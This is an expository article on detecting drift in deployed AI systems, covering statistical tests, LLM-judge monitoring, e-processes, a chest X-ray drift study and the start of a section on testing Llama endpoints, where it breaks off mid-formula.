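# Detecting drift in deployed AI systems with distributional tests and evaluator-based monitoring

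## What drift is, and two ways to watch for it

Drift is a change over time in a deployed AI system's inputs, its behaviour or the quality of its outputs. It can be gradual, as when customers begin to ask about different topics, or sudden, as when a supplier replaces the model behind a service. Developers test a system before they release it, and the test results reflect the system and its users at that time. Monitoring for drift means checking regularly whether those results still apply.

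Earlier work on drift dealt mostly with prediction programs, such as a filter that labels emails as spam. In that work, drift meant a change in the incoming data or in which labels were correct. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, need a broader notion. An LLM product combines a model with documents retrieved for it, external tools, user feedback and rules about what to refuse. Any of these can change while the chat window looks the same to the customer.

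### What can change

Take a company whose assistant answers customers' questions about bills and refunds.

Input shift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, is a change in what people ask while the right answer to each question stays the same. For example, the company raises its prices, and for two weeks far more customers than usual ask for refunds, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

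Concept change is a change in the right answer to the same question. (Many authors call this concept drift, though some use that term for drift in general.) For example, if the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the answer "You have 30 days" becomes wrong, even if the customer and the assistant use the same words as before.

System drift is a change in a monitored system's outputs or quality. For example, an assistant that used to cite the right invoice might often cite the wrong one after an engineer edits its instructions or the supplier updates the model.

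Judge drift is a change in how an evaluator scores answers. The evaluator can be a program, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to score another system's outputs against a rubric. If the evaluator becomes stricter, an answer that scored 0.9 last month might score 0.8 today.

A formula shows how these changes meet in a single number. Let $P_t(x)$ be the share of question $x$ among all questions at time $t$, $Q_t(r\mid x)$ the probability that the assistant gives response $r$ to it, and $J_t(x,r)$ the evaluator's score for that response. The average score is then

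$$\bar S_t=\sum_x P_t(x)\sum_r Q_t(r\mid x)\,J_t(x,r).$$

Input shift alters $P$, system drift alters $Q$, and judge drift alters $J$. Concept change alters what $J$ should be, so the average score moves only after somebody updates the rubric.

### Comparing samples and scoring outputs

A distributional test compares two samples of inputs or outputs, one from a reference period that the team accepts as normal and one from the recent past. The analyst picks a measure of difference, such as the gap in the share of refund questions or the distance between the samples' average embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text). The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that random sampling would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. An ordinary 5% test raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

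A distributional test needs only the team's logs. Nobody has to know the right answers, so the test can run on every question from the first day, but it also can't show whether the answers are good.

Evaluator-based monitoring tracks quality scores over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual setup for LLM products, in which a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard shows the rolling mean, and an on-call team gets an alert when the mean drifts down. The score can also measure something narrower than overall quality. Xie's candidates include corrections by human users, the consistency of retrieved documents, and the error rate within one group of users.

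Besides logs, this method needs a rubric and an evaluator to apply it. If the evaluator is a language model, the team also needs human labels for at least a sample if it wants to trust the model's marks. Scoring is easy when software can check the result directly, such as by running tests on code. Refund disputes are harder to score, and human marking is slow enough that most teams would give at least part of the work to an LLM judge.

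### One falling average and its possible causes

Suppose 80% of the questions put to the assistant are about billing, where its answers score 0.95 on average, and 20% are about refunds, where they score 0.70. The mean score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The table shows how each type of change affects that mean and two distributional tests. In the last row, the new refund policy makes many old answers wrong, and the team has updated the rubric to reflect the policy.

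| What changed | Billing / refund share | Billing and refund scores | Mean score | Test on questions | Test on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 / 20 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.90 | no reaction | no reaction |
| More refund questions | 50 / 50 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.825 | reacts | reacts |
| Worse billing answers | 80 / 20 | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.82 | no reaction | reacts if the worse answers also differ in form or wording |
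| Judge stricter by 0.08 | 80 / 20 | 0.87, 0.62 | 0.82 | no reaction | no reaction |
| New refund policy | 80 / 20 | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.82 | no reaction | no reaction |

The mean falls by about the same amount in each case, so a team that watches only the mean cannot tell a price rise from a broken model. Splitting the score by type of question identifies a changed mix, since both component scores stay the same. It is less conclusive in the other cases, because a stricter judge and a model that has become worse by 0.08 at everything both produce scores of 0.87 and 0.62. To tell these apart, the team can have the judge rescore old, stored answers. Changes to the assistant don't affect those answers, so lower scores on them suggest that the judge has changed.

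Changes can also cancel each other out. If billing quality falls to 0.85 while the judge becomes more lenient by 0.08, the scores become 0.93 and 0.78. The mean is 0.90 again, so the dashboard shows no change even though the system has become worse.

Distributional tests have the opposite weakness: they raise alarms about changes that do no harm. If refund questions disappear, a test on the questions raises a strong alarm even though the mean score rises to 0.95. Large samples make this problem worse. With 100,000 questions in each period, a rise in the refund share from 20% to 21% is more than five standard errors from zero, so the test is almost certain to detect it, although mean quality falls by only 0.0025. A statistically significant result tells the team how sure it can be that something changed, but the team still has to judge whether the change needs a response.

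### False alarms, power and delay

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size with a given amount of data. Its detection delay is the time, or the number of items, between the change and the alarm.

A test detects drift more reliably when it has more data. Suppose an evaluator passes or fails each of the support assistant's answers, and it passes 90% in the reference period. If the pass rate then falls to 82%, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level will detect the fall roughly three times in four with 100 answers, and almost every time with 400. But a team that scores 100 answers a week needs four weeks to collect 400, and customers receive the worse answers in the meantime.

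Xie writes the general monitor as an alarm time,

$$\tau=\inf\{t\ge 1: W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\},$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_t$ are the monitored scores so far, $W_t$ is a statistic that combines them, and $\tau$ is the first moment at which the statistic exceeds the limit $b$. A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. No choice of $b$ escapes that trade, although a better statistic $W_t$ improves its terms. Where to set the limit depends on what follows an alarm. Xie mentions recalibration, auditing, human review and the suspension of a feature, and a team can afford a needless audit more often than a needless shutdown.

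### Why a daily 5% test produces false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance, but a monitor runs many tests. If a team tests a fresh sample every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

Testing all the accumulated data instead makes the false-alarm rate grow more slowly, because today's sample contains yesterday's and the results are similar, but the rate still grows. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues for equally spaced looks at growing data, in which the false-alarm rate reaches 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, with most common tests, an analyst who keeps collecting data and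 stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will reach one with probability 1, even if there is nothing to find.

Statisticians have complained since the 1940s about repeatedly checking a test as data arrive, but the practice persists, and software has made it easier. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) examine A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results on a dashboard. They call the usual p-values "wholly unreliable" for users who make decisions while watching them continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey respondents who chose between two profiles by a coin flip, so every real effect was zero. Checking a conventional p-value after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, severely inflated the false positive rate. Monitoring of AI systems has the same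 problem. The rolling 5% test that Li calls the industry default raised false alarms on 75% of streams that had no drift.

One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each look at the data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's calculation for a clinical trial with ten looks. Without adjustment, ten looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% per look brings it back to 5%. This works well for a trial, which follows a protocol and has a planned end. A support assistant runs indefinitely, so nobody can say how many looks to correct for.

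### Testing by betting

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and a team can check it after every item without raising the false-alarm rate. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a bet. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1, bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and reinvests everything in each round. No strategy reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true, so if the sceptic grows rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

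Suppose the hypothesis is that the assistant fails on at most 10% of questions. The sceptic multiplies the stake by 2.8 after each failure and by 0.8 after each success. If the true failure rate is $p$, the expected factor per item is

$$2.8\,p+0.8\,(1-p)=0.8+2p,$$

which is exactly 1 at a failure rate of 10% and less than 1 below it. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20.

Two failures among the first 20 items leave the sceptic with $2.8^2\times0.8^{18}\approx0.14$, a heavy loss. Six failures leave $2.8^6\times0.8^{14}\approx21.2$, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. This is consistent with the average speed of detection at a true failure rate of 30%. At that rate, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by $0.3\ln 2.8+0.7\ln 0.8\approx0.153$ per item, so reaching the threshold takes about $\ln 20/0.153\approx20$ items. The average wait is slightly longer because the bet that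 triggers the alarm usually takes the stake somewhat past 20.

The limit of 20 comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) puts it in words, the probability that the sceptic's capital ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the game continues. In symbols, if $M_t$ is the stake after $t$ items and the hypothesis is true,

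$$\Pr\left(\exists\, t\ge1: M_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 1/0.05 = 20. This gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, whereas an ordinary test limits that chance to 5% only for a single look.

Ville's inequality holds because no stopping rule can raise the sceptic's expected final stake above the initial 1 if the game is fair or worse and the stake never drops below zero. Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the probability of reaching 20 were above one in twenty, the expected final stake would exceed 1, which is impossible. The items don't have to be independent, as long as the next item's chance of failure, given everything that came before, is at most 10%. This matters for chat logs, where one confused customer can produce six related questions in a row.

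The same construction works for any score between 0 and 1. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) covers this general case. To test whether the mean score is still at least 0.90, the sceptic multiplies the stake after each score $s$ by $1+\lambda(0.90-s)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda=2$, a score of 0 gives a factor of 2.8 and a score of 1 gives 0.8, as in the bet above, while a score of 0.6 gives 1.6. The sceptic may change $\lambda$ as data arrive, as long as each choice uses only past items. A value of 10 would be too large, an error Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", because a single perfect score would reduce the stake to zero and it would stay there whatever the later scores were.

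The boldness of the bets also determines which changes the monitor can find in reasonable time. Factors of 2.8 and 0.8 suit a jump in the failure rate from 10% to 28%, since 2.8 = 0.28/0.10 and 0.8 = 0.72/0.90. But the support assistant's failure rate rises only to 18% when its mean falls to 0.82. At that rate, the stake hardly grows with these factors, and the alarm would take more than 1,000 items on average. Factors of 1.8 and about 0.91 suit a rise to 18% and reduce the average wait to about 100 items. A team that does not know which change to expect can put half of the initial stake on each bet and add up the proceeds. This seems worthwhile, because at worst one half must reach 20 by itself, a fortyfold gain, which takes about 24 more items for the smaller change.

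Continuous checking need not reduce a test's power overall. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses to keep the rates of false alarms and missed detections at 5% each. A sequential test of the kind Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s places the same sort of bet on every toss and multiplies the results together, and it also stops when the evidence for a fair coin is strong enough. When the coin was biased, it needed 139 tosses on average and detected the bias 96% of the time. Distributional tests can take this form too. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) turns the comparison of two samples into a sequence of bets.

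A simple e-process used as a permanent monitor becomes slower to detect drift after a long healthy period, because the sceptic keeps losing during that period. After 100 items at a failure rate of 10%, the 2.8/0.8 bet has typically shrunk the stake to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. If the rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 84 items, compared with 20 if the rate had been 30% from the start.

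Factory engineers worked on this kind of problem long before anyone monitored software. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart, a plot of measurements over time with limits beyond which an engineer looks for a cause. In 1954, E. S. Page of Cambridge published CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from a target and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative. Applying Page's rule to the logarithm of the sceptic's stake stops past losses from piling up, so the delay no longer grows with the length of the healthy period, but it also removes the lifetime guarantee. Because the sum can always restart, it will eventually cross any fixed limit even in a healthy process, so engineers rate a CUSUM chart by the average time between its false alarms.

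## Testing inputs and outputs of a chest X-ray classifier during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within a few weeks, which gave researchers a large natural drift for testing monitors. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The images date from January 2016 to December 2020.

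The team monitored an image classifier that gives each X-ray a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of X-rays, and the team trained it further on 10,000 of the hospitals' own images from the first half of 2016. The team measured accuracy as agreement with CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports.

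From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, became frequent in the images, and patients with other illnesses came to hospital less often. Radiologists could easily see both changes. For a classifier with these 14 labels, these changes are mainly input shift.

Kore and colleagues compared accuracy tracking with distributional tests. Their main accuracy measure was the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with a given finding higher than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the image test, a neural network called an autoencoder compressed each X-ray to 512 numbers. The output test used the classifier's 14 probabilities, and a combined test used all 526 numbers. Each test used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between an older sample and a newer one, taking all of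 that test's numbers into account together.

### Testing one number at a time

Simpler tests look at a single number per image. Take the classifier's probability of pneumonia for five X-rays from the reference period and five recent ones:

- Reference: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60
- Recent: 0.15, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test considers every possible value $z$, computes the share of each sample at or below it, and takes the largest gap between the two shares:

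$$D=\sup_z\left|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|.$$

At 0.35, the reference share is 0.8 and the recent share is 0.2. This gap of 0.6 is the largest at any value. With five images per sample, a gap of 0.6 or more occurs by chance about 36% of the time, so these ten images are no evidence of drift. For larger samples of $n$ images, a test at the 5% level requires a gap of about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.19 for 100 images per sample and 0.03 for 4,000.

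A classifier with 14 outputs needs 14 such tests, and false alarms add up across outputs as they do across repeated looks. If the outputs are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a test signals drift only if its p-value is at most 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less even if the outputs depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of 14 events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The correction also lowers power, and the loss grows with the number of features. Testing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately would require a p-value of about one in a million. The correction covers only the features tested on one occasion, so a team that repeats the tests every week still has the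 problem of repeated looks.

The population stability index, or PSI, is a cruder measure that banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The analyst sorts the values into bins and compares the share $e_i$ of reference items in each bin with the share $a_i$ of recent ones:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose 70% of the pneumonia probabilities used to be low, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The population stability index is the sum of one term for each group, here 0.067, 0.041 and 0.069, or about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates a negligible change and one above 0.25 a large change.

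Unlike a p-value, the PSI and those limits don't adjust for sample size. With ten bins and 100 images per period, random sampling alone gives an average PSI of roughly 0.18, so a small clinic would see values above 0.1 most of the time. With 4,000 images per period, the average is below 0.005.

### Why test the classifier's outputs

Single pixels carry little information about disease. Lipton, Wang and Smola presented black-box shift detection in 2018, which tests the classifier's predictions instead of the images. The method is called "black-box" because the analyst needs only the classifier's outputs.

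A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. If a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags

$$0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.7\,\pi$$

of all patients. When the share with pneumonia rises from 10% to 30%, the flagged share rises from 17% to 31%, and the hospital can observe this without a single confirmed diagnosis. Any change in $\pi$ changes the flagged share as long as the two rates, 80% and 10%, differ. With more than two classes, the equivalent condition is that the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class, is invertible.

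The calculation assumes label shift, meaning that pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as before. COVID-19 did not fully fit this assumption because it also brought a new pattern of findings. The method can still respond to such a change if the new images raise or lower the classifier's probabilities.

### The first wave

For the pandemic period, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, 30 days apart, and moved both windows forward through the data. They lengthened the windows to get enough images when too few patients came in at the start of the pandemic.

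The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the AUROC barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in the patients. The results support this well, but they leave open whether the hospital needed the alarm. The AUROC depends on how the classifier ranks images with a finding against images without it, and a rise in the number of sick patients need not change that ranking. The classifier may have continued to recognise the 14 findings as well as before.

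The classifier may also have become worse without the labels showing it, since CheXpert was labelling reports about a new disease. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect an automatic labelling program, and the study has no independent set of human labels from spring 2020 to check this. The p-values are also not corrected for multiple comparisons, so one value below 0.05 in a long series would mean little by itself, though an alarm that coincides with a pandemic is more convincing.

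### Artificial shifts and the number of images

To find out which changes the tests could detect, the team also created drifts of known size. They compared 4,000 images from the ordinary mix of patients with a second set of 4,000, part of which they had replaced with images from one group, such as men or patients over 65. They raised the replaced share from 5% to 50% and repeated each comparison ten times with different images.

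The combined test detected an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced only 5% of the sample, but it needed 30% for patients over 65 and for inpatients. Part of the difference may come from how common each group already was. Young adults made up 6% of the hospitals' patients, so a 5% replacement raises their share to nearly 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and a 30% replacement raises this only to 73%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tests detected extra inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they point out that it might lead a hospital to notice a change among its younger patients sooner than one among its older patients.

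Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined test detected an excess of men once images of men had replaced 40% of the newer sample. If half of the patients are normally men, that raises their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at the largest replacement. A big radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days and a small one in months, so the small one would detect such a change much later. The COVID-19 comparison found a difference with 500 images, which suggests that the pandemic altered the X-rays far more than an excess of men does.

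Accuracy scores hardly changed in most of these experiments either. When the team added patients from one hospital site, the scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but they were very noisy, which made the 14 curves hard to follow.

### The benchmark behind these methods

Kore and colleagues took their approach from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compared ways of detecting shifts in two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Rabanser and colleagues altered the newer sample by adding noise, rotating, moving or enlarging images, removing images of one class, or making tiny changes that mislead a classifier. They varied the strength of the change, the share of affected images and the number of images available, and averaged the results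 over five random splits of the data.

The table shows how often each method detected a shift at the 5% significance level, averaged over all types of shift. The first two rows use Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction. The third uses a chi-squared test, which compares counts per class, and the last tests whether a newly trained classifier can tell old images from new ones better than chance.

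| What the method compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old against new, by a second classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the probabilities was the best method overall, even for shifts that violated its theoretical assumption. Reducing each set of probabilities to the chosen class discarded much of the information. Rabanser and colleagues were also surprised that separate tests with the strict Bonferroni correction did about as well as tests on all the numbers together.

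The averages combine very different results. When the newer sample contained only zeros and some were distorted, the best method detected the change every time with 20 or more images. When some of the zeros were missing, it succeeded 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. It missed faint noise nine times out of ten, even with 10,000 images. These results are useful for ranking methods from the late 2010s, but digits and thumbnail photographs are much simpler than X-rays, and each comparison was a single test with no monitoring over time.

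### Harmless shifts and invisible concept changes

In the benchmark, the tests also raised alarms about two harmless shifts. MNIST's training and test sets should have the same distribution, but Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between them. Many of the unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. The smallest p-value for the sixes was $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3\times10^{-5}$. In COIL-100, another dataset, the older sample showed objects from one side and the newer sample showed them from the other. The tests correctly detected this shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

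As with the support assistant's refund questions, large samples make such alarms more common. With 100,000 images per period, a gap of only 0.006 triggers an alarm in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A large hospital therefore gets alarms about trivial shifts, since its patients always differ somewhat from month to month with the weather, the holidays and the referring doctors. With only 500 images, a small hospital may miss a serious shift.

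Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that were harmless by design. The last layer of a typical X-ray classifier turns an internal list of numbers $h$ into outputs by computing $Wh+b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fixed after training. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b,$$

and every output stays the same. In the two public classifiers they studied, $h$ had 1,024 numbers, and 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions had no effect on any of the 18 outputs. The team shifted the internal numbers along such directions in six experiments. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six, and a test on the outputs raised none.

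They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. With 200 images per sample, the test on internal numbers raised alarms in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The internal test is not always more sensitive, however. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, the team pushed the outputs up directly, and the internal test missed all six changes while the output test detected the four larger ones.

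A more basic problem is concept change, in which the correct output for a given input changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a new strain of microbe is especially dangerous to children, the correct risk estimate for a child rises even though the child's record looks the same as before. A distributional test uses only the record $x$ and the program's prediction $f(x)$. If the mix of records and the program are both unchanged, the distribution of $x$ and $f(x)$ is unchanged too, so the test will raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, however many records it has.

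### Testing the error rate instead

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore shifts in themselves and raise an alarm only when the model makes noticeably more errors. Let $R_{\text{ref}}$ be the error rate in the reference period, $R_{\text{now}}$ the error rate in use, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate. The hypothesis under test is then

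$$R_{\text{now}}\le R_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon.$$

This covers concept change as well as input shift, since either one counts only if it produces errors. The monitor doesn't know either error rate exactly. It therefore computes an upper bound $U$ for the reference error from a labelled sample, and after each new labelled case it updates a lower bound $L_t$ for the current error. The alarm sounds when

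$$L_t>U+\varepsilon.$$

The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, or repeated checking would cause false alarms. One way to get such a bound is to run an e-process against each possible error rate and take the lowest rate not yet ruled out. If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 2.5%, the monitor's lifetime false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

Suppose the classifier erred on 10% of 1,000 labelled reference images. In one of their simulations, a sample of that size added about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty, which would make $U$ 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the monitor is confident that the current error rate is above 17.5%. A rise from 10% to 16% would exceed the tolerance but probably never cause an alarm, so a hospital that wants to detect such a rise needs more reference labels or a smaller tolerance.

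Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether a classifier's error rate rose by 10 points when images of digits were distorted. Moving the digits sideways consistently harmed accuracy, although it would hardly bother a person, while other distortions that look worse did little damage. When they added fog to photographs, only the densest fog reliably made a classifier's sets of candidate answers omit the correct one too often. A test for any difference would have raised the same alarm for harmful and harmless distortions.

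Like a simple e-process, the method is slow to detect a decline after a long period of good performance. If the data drift, its guarantee applies to the average error since deployment. After 10,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, a jump to 30% lifts the average above 17.5% only after another 6,000 cases. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ cases, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate of each test. For $\delta=0.05$, this guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so $\delta$ must be far smaller in practice. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that a later method for detecting the moment of change has a shorter expected delay when the shift raises the model's average loss more.

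### WATCH and the search for a cause

An error tracker can show that quality has fallen, but staff must find the cause. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to distinguish an input shift from a concept change. It starts with a set of labelled cases and the size of the model's error on each. When a new case's label arrives, WATCH computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of earlier errors that were larger, with ties split at random. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but if the model has become worse, it is usually small.

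WATCH then bets against the hypothesis that the shares are evenly spread. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by $1-(p-0.5)$, which gives 1.48 for $p=0.02$ and 0.6 for $p=0.9$. The method splits its stake among bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 100 limits the lifetime false-alarm rate to 1%.

The method described so far would also raise alarms about harmless input shifts, so WATCH runs a second betting process on the inputs alone. When that process detects a new mix of patients, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current patients. It learns the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish old patients from new ones. If a hospital starts seeing more young adults, WATCH then judges whether a new error is unusual by comparing it with errors on other young adults.

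Which of the two processes reacts suggests the cause. If only the input process reacts, the input shift is mild and the model can probably stay in use. If both react, WATCH attributes the alarm to an input shift too severe for reweighting, for instance because the earlier data contain no similar patients. If only the error process reacts, the likely cause is a concept change. This reasoning is less reliable when two changes coincide. An epidemic can bring in different patients and also change what their symptoms mean, and WATCH would then attribute the whole alarm to the change in patients.

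In a test on medical spending data, a mild shift began after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time. Conformal betting without the weights raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. For harmful concept changes, Prinster and colleagues measured the average number of cases until the alarm on three datasets:

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime guarantee | Error tracking, lifetime guarantee | WATCH, with restarts | Error tracking, with restarts |
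|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is at least three times as fast as the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas when both control the probability of ever raising a false alarm. When both may restart and control only the average time between false alarms, WATCH is slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bicycle data.

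Podkopaev and Ramdas had earlier judged conformal betting, the technique that WATCH extends, less favourably. In their simulations it often missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points. If the shift was present from the first case, the method had no earlier data to compare it with and didn't detect it. Even with 100 normal cases first, only a small fraction of runs raised an alarm. WATCH starts from a labelled reference set, so it has data for comparison from the first case. The two teams also studied different shifts, so their results don't contradict each other. A hospital would benefit from testing both methods on its own past data.

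An alarm from the error tracker means, for example, that accuracy has fallen by more than five points. But WATCH also bets on unusually small errors, so in principle it can raise an alarm about a model that has improved.

### When labels arrive late

Both methods need the true label of each case they count. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late and in batches. Their false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the monitor updates its bound when the labels come in, but the alarm comes later. If a hospital sees 100 patients a day and confirms diagnoses after 30 days, WATCH's delay of 116 cases on the medical data would become about 31 days, about one to see the cases and 30 to wait for their labels. Until the labels arrive, only the input process can run, and it cannot detect a concept change.

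When labels arrive late, the first ones can also be unrepresentative. If doctors confirm severe cases first, the earliest labels describe the sickest patients. A fixed sampling plan creates a similar problem. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, and the classifier errs on 5% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 6.5%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the real error rate rises to 18.5% while the monthly check still gives 6.5%.

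Tests on inputs are useful here even though they can't measure quality. Kore and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to collect new labels and when to change the sampling plan. Rabanser and colleagues labelled only the images that their second classifier most confidently identified as new, and found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the full sample was enough for a good estimate of the first classifier's accuracy.

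Badea and colleagues tested how well nine signals could estimate a classifier's loss of quality from unlabelled data alone. They fitted each signal to the effects of nine kinds of image distortion on one classifier, then used it to predict the effects of a tenth kind on another. Their main measure of harm was the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. The shift in the classifier's average probabilities predicted this increase with a mean error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average increase. Signals from the classifier's internal numbers were no better than that guess.

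The order reversed when Badea and colleagues predicted the loss in AUROC. The best internal signal had an error 43% smaller than the guess, while the shift in average probabilities had an error 63% larger. All the distortions were artificial, and both classifiers had fallen short of the team's preset minimum AUROC of 0.75, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hospital. A plausible reason for the reversal is that the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves, while the AUROC depends only on how they rank the patients. If so, a hospital that starts treatment above a certain probability would need a different warning signal from one that uses the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

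## Testing whether 31 Llama endpoints served the published model

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, the billions of numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Most customers instead pay a company to run a model and answer requests through an API, an interface for other programs. An endpoint is the address where one company serves one model. The customer sees only the text it returns. The company can save money by storing the weights less precisely, and it can also change its software or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) without telling anyone.

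In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test of whether an endpoint serves the published model and applied it to 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies have since changed their models and services, so the results describe only that summer. The test is still useful to know because researchers compare later methods with it.

The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. For an open model such as Llama, the reference is a copy of the published weights that the tester runs. For a closed model, the tester can use the service's earlier answers as the reference, which makes the audit a test for drift. A probe set is a fixed set of prompts that a team sends repeatedly. Because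 the prompts stay the same, a change in the answers must come from the system and not from its users.

The test needs more than one answer per prompt, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. Auditors had mostly avoided this problem by scoring answers to fixed questions, as researchers did with GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Gao and colleagues wanted a test that also works for tasks that no program can score, such as summarization and conversation.

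### The maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, which the X-ray study also used, measures the distance between two distributions. It needs a kernel, which is a function $k$ that says how similar two items are. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference distribution $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the service's distribution $Q$, the distance is

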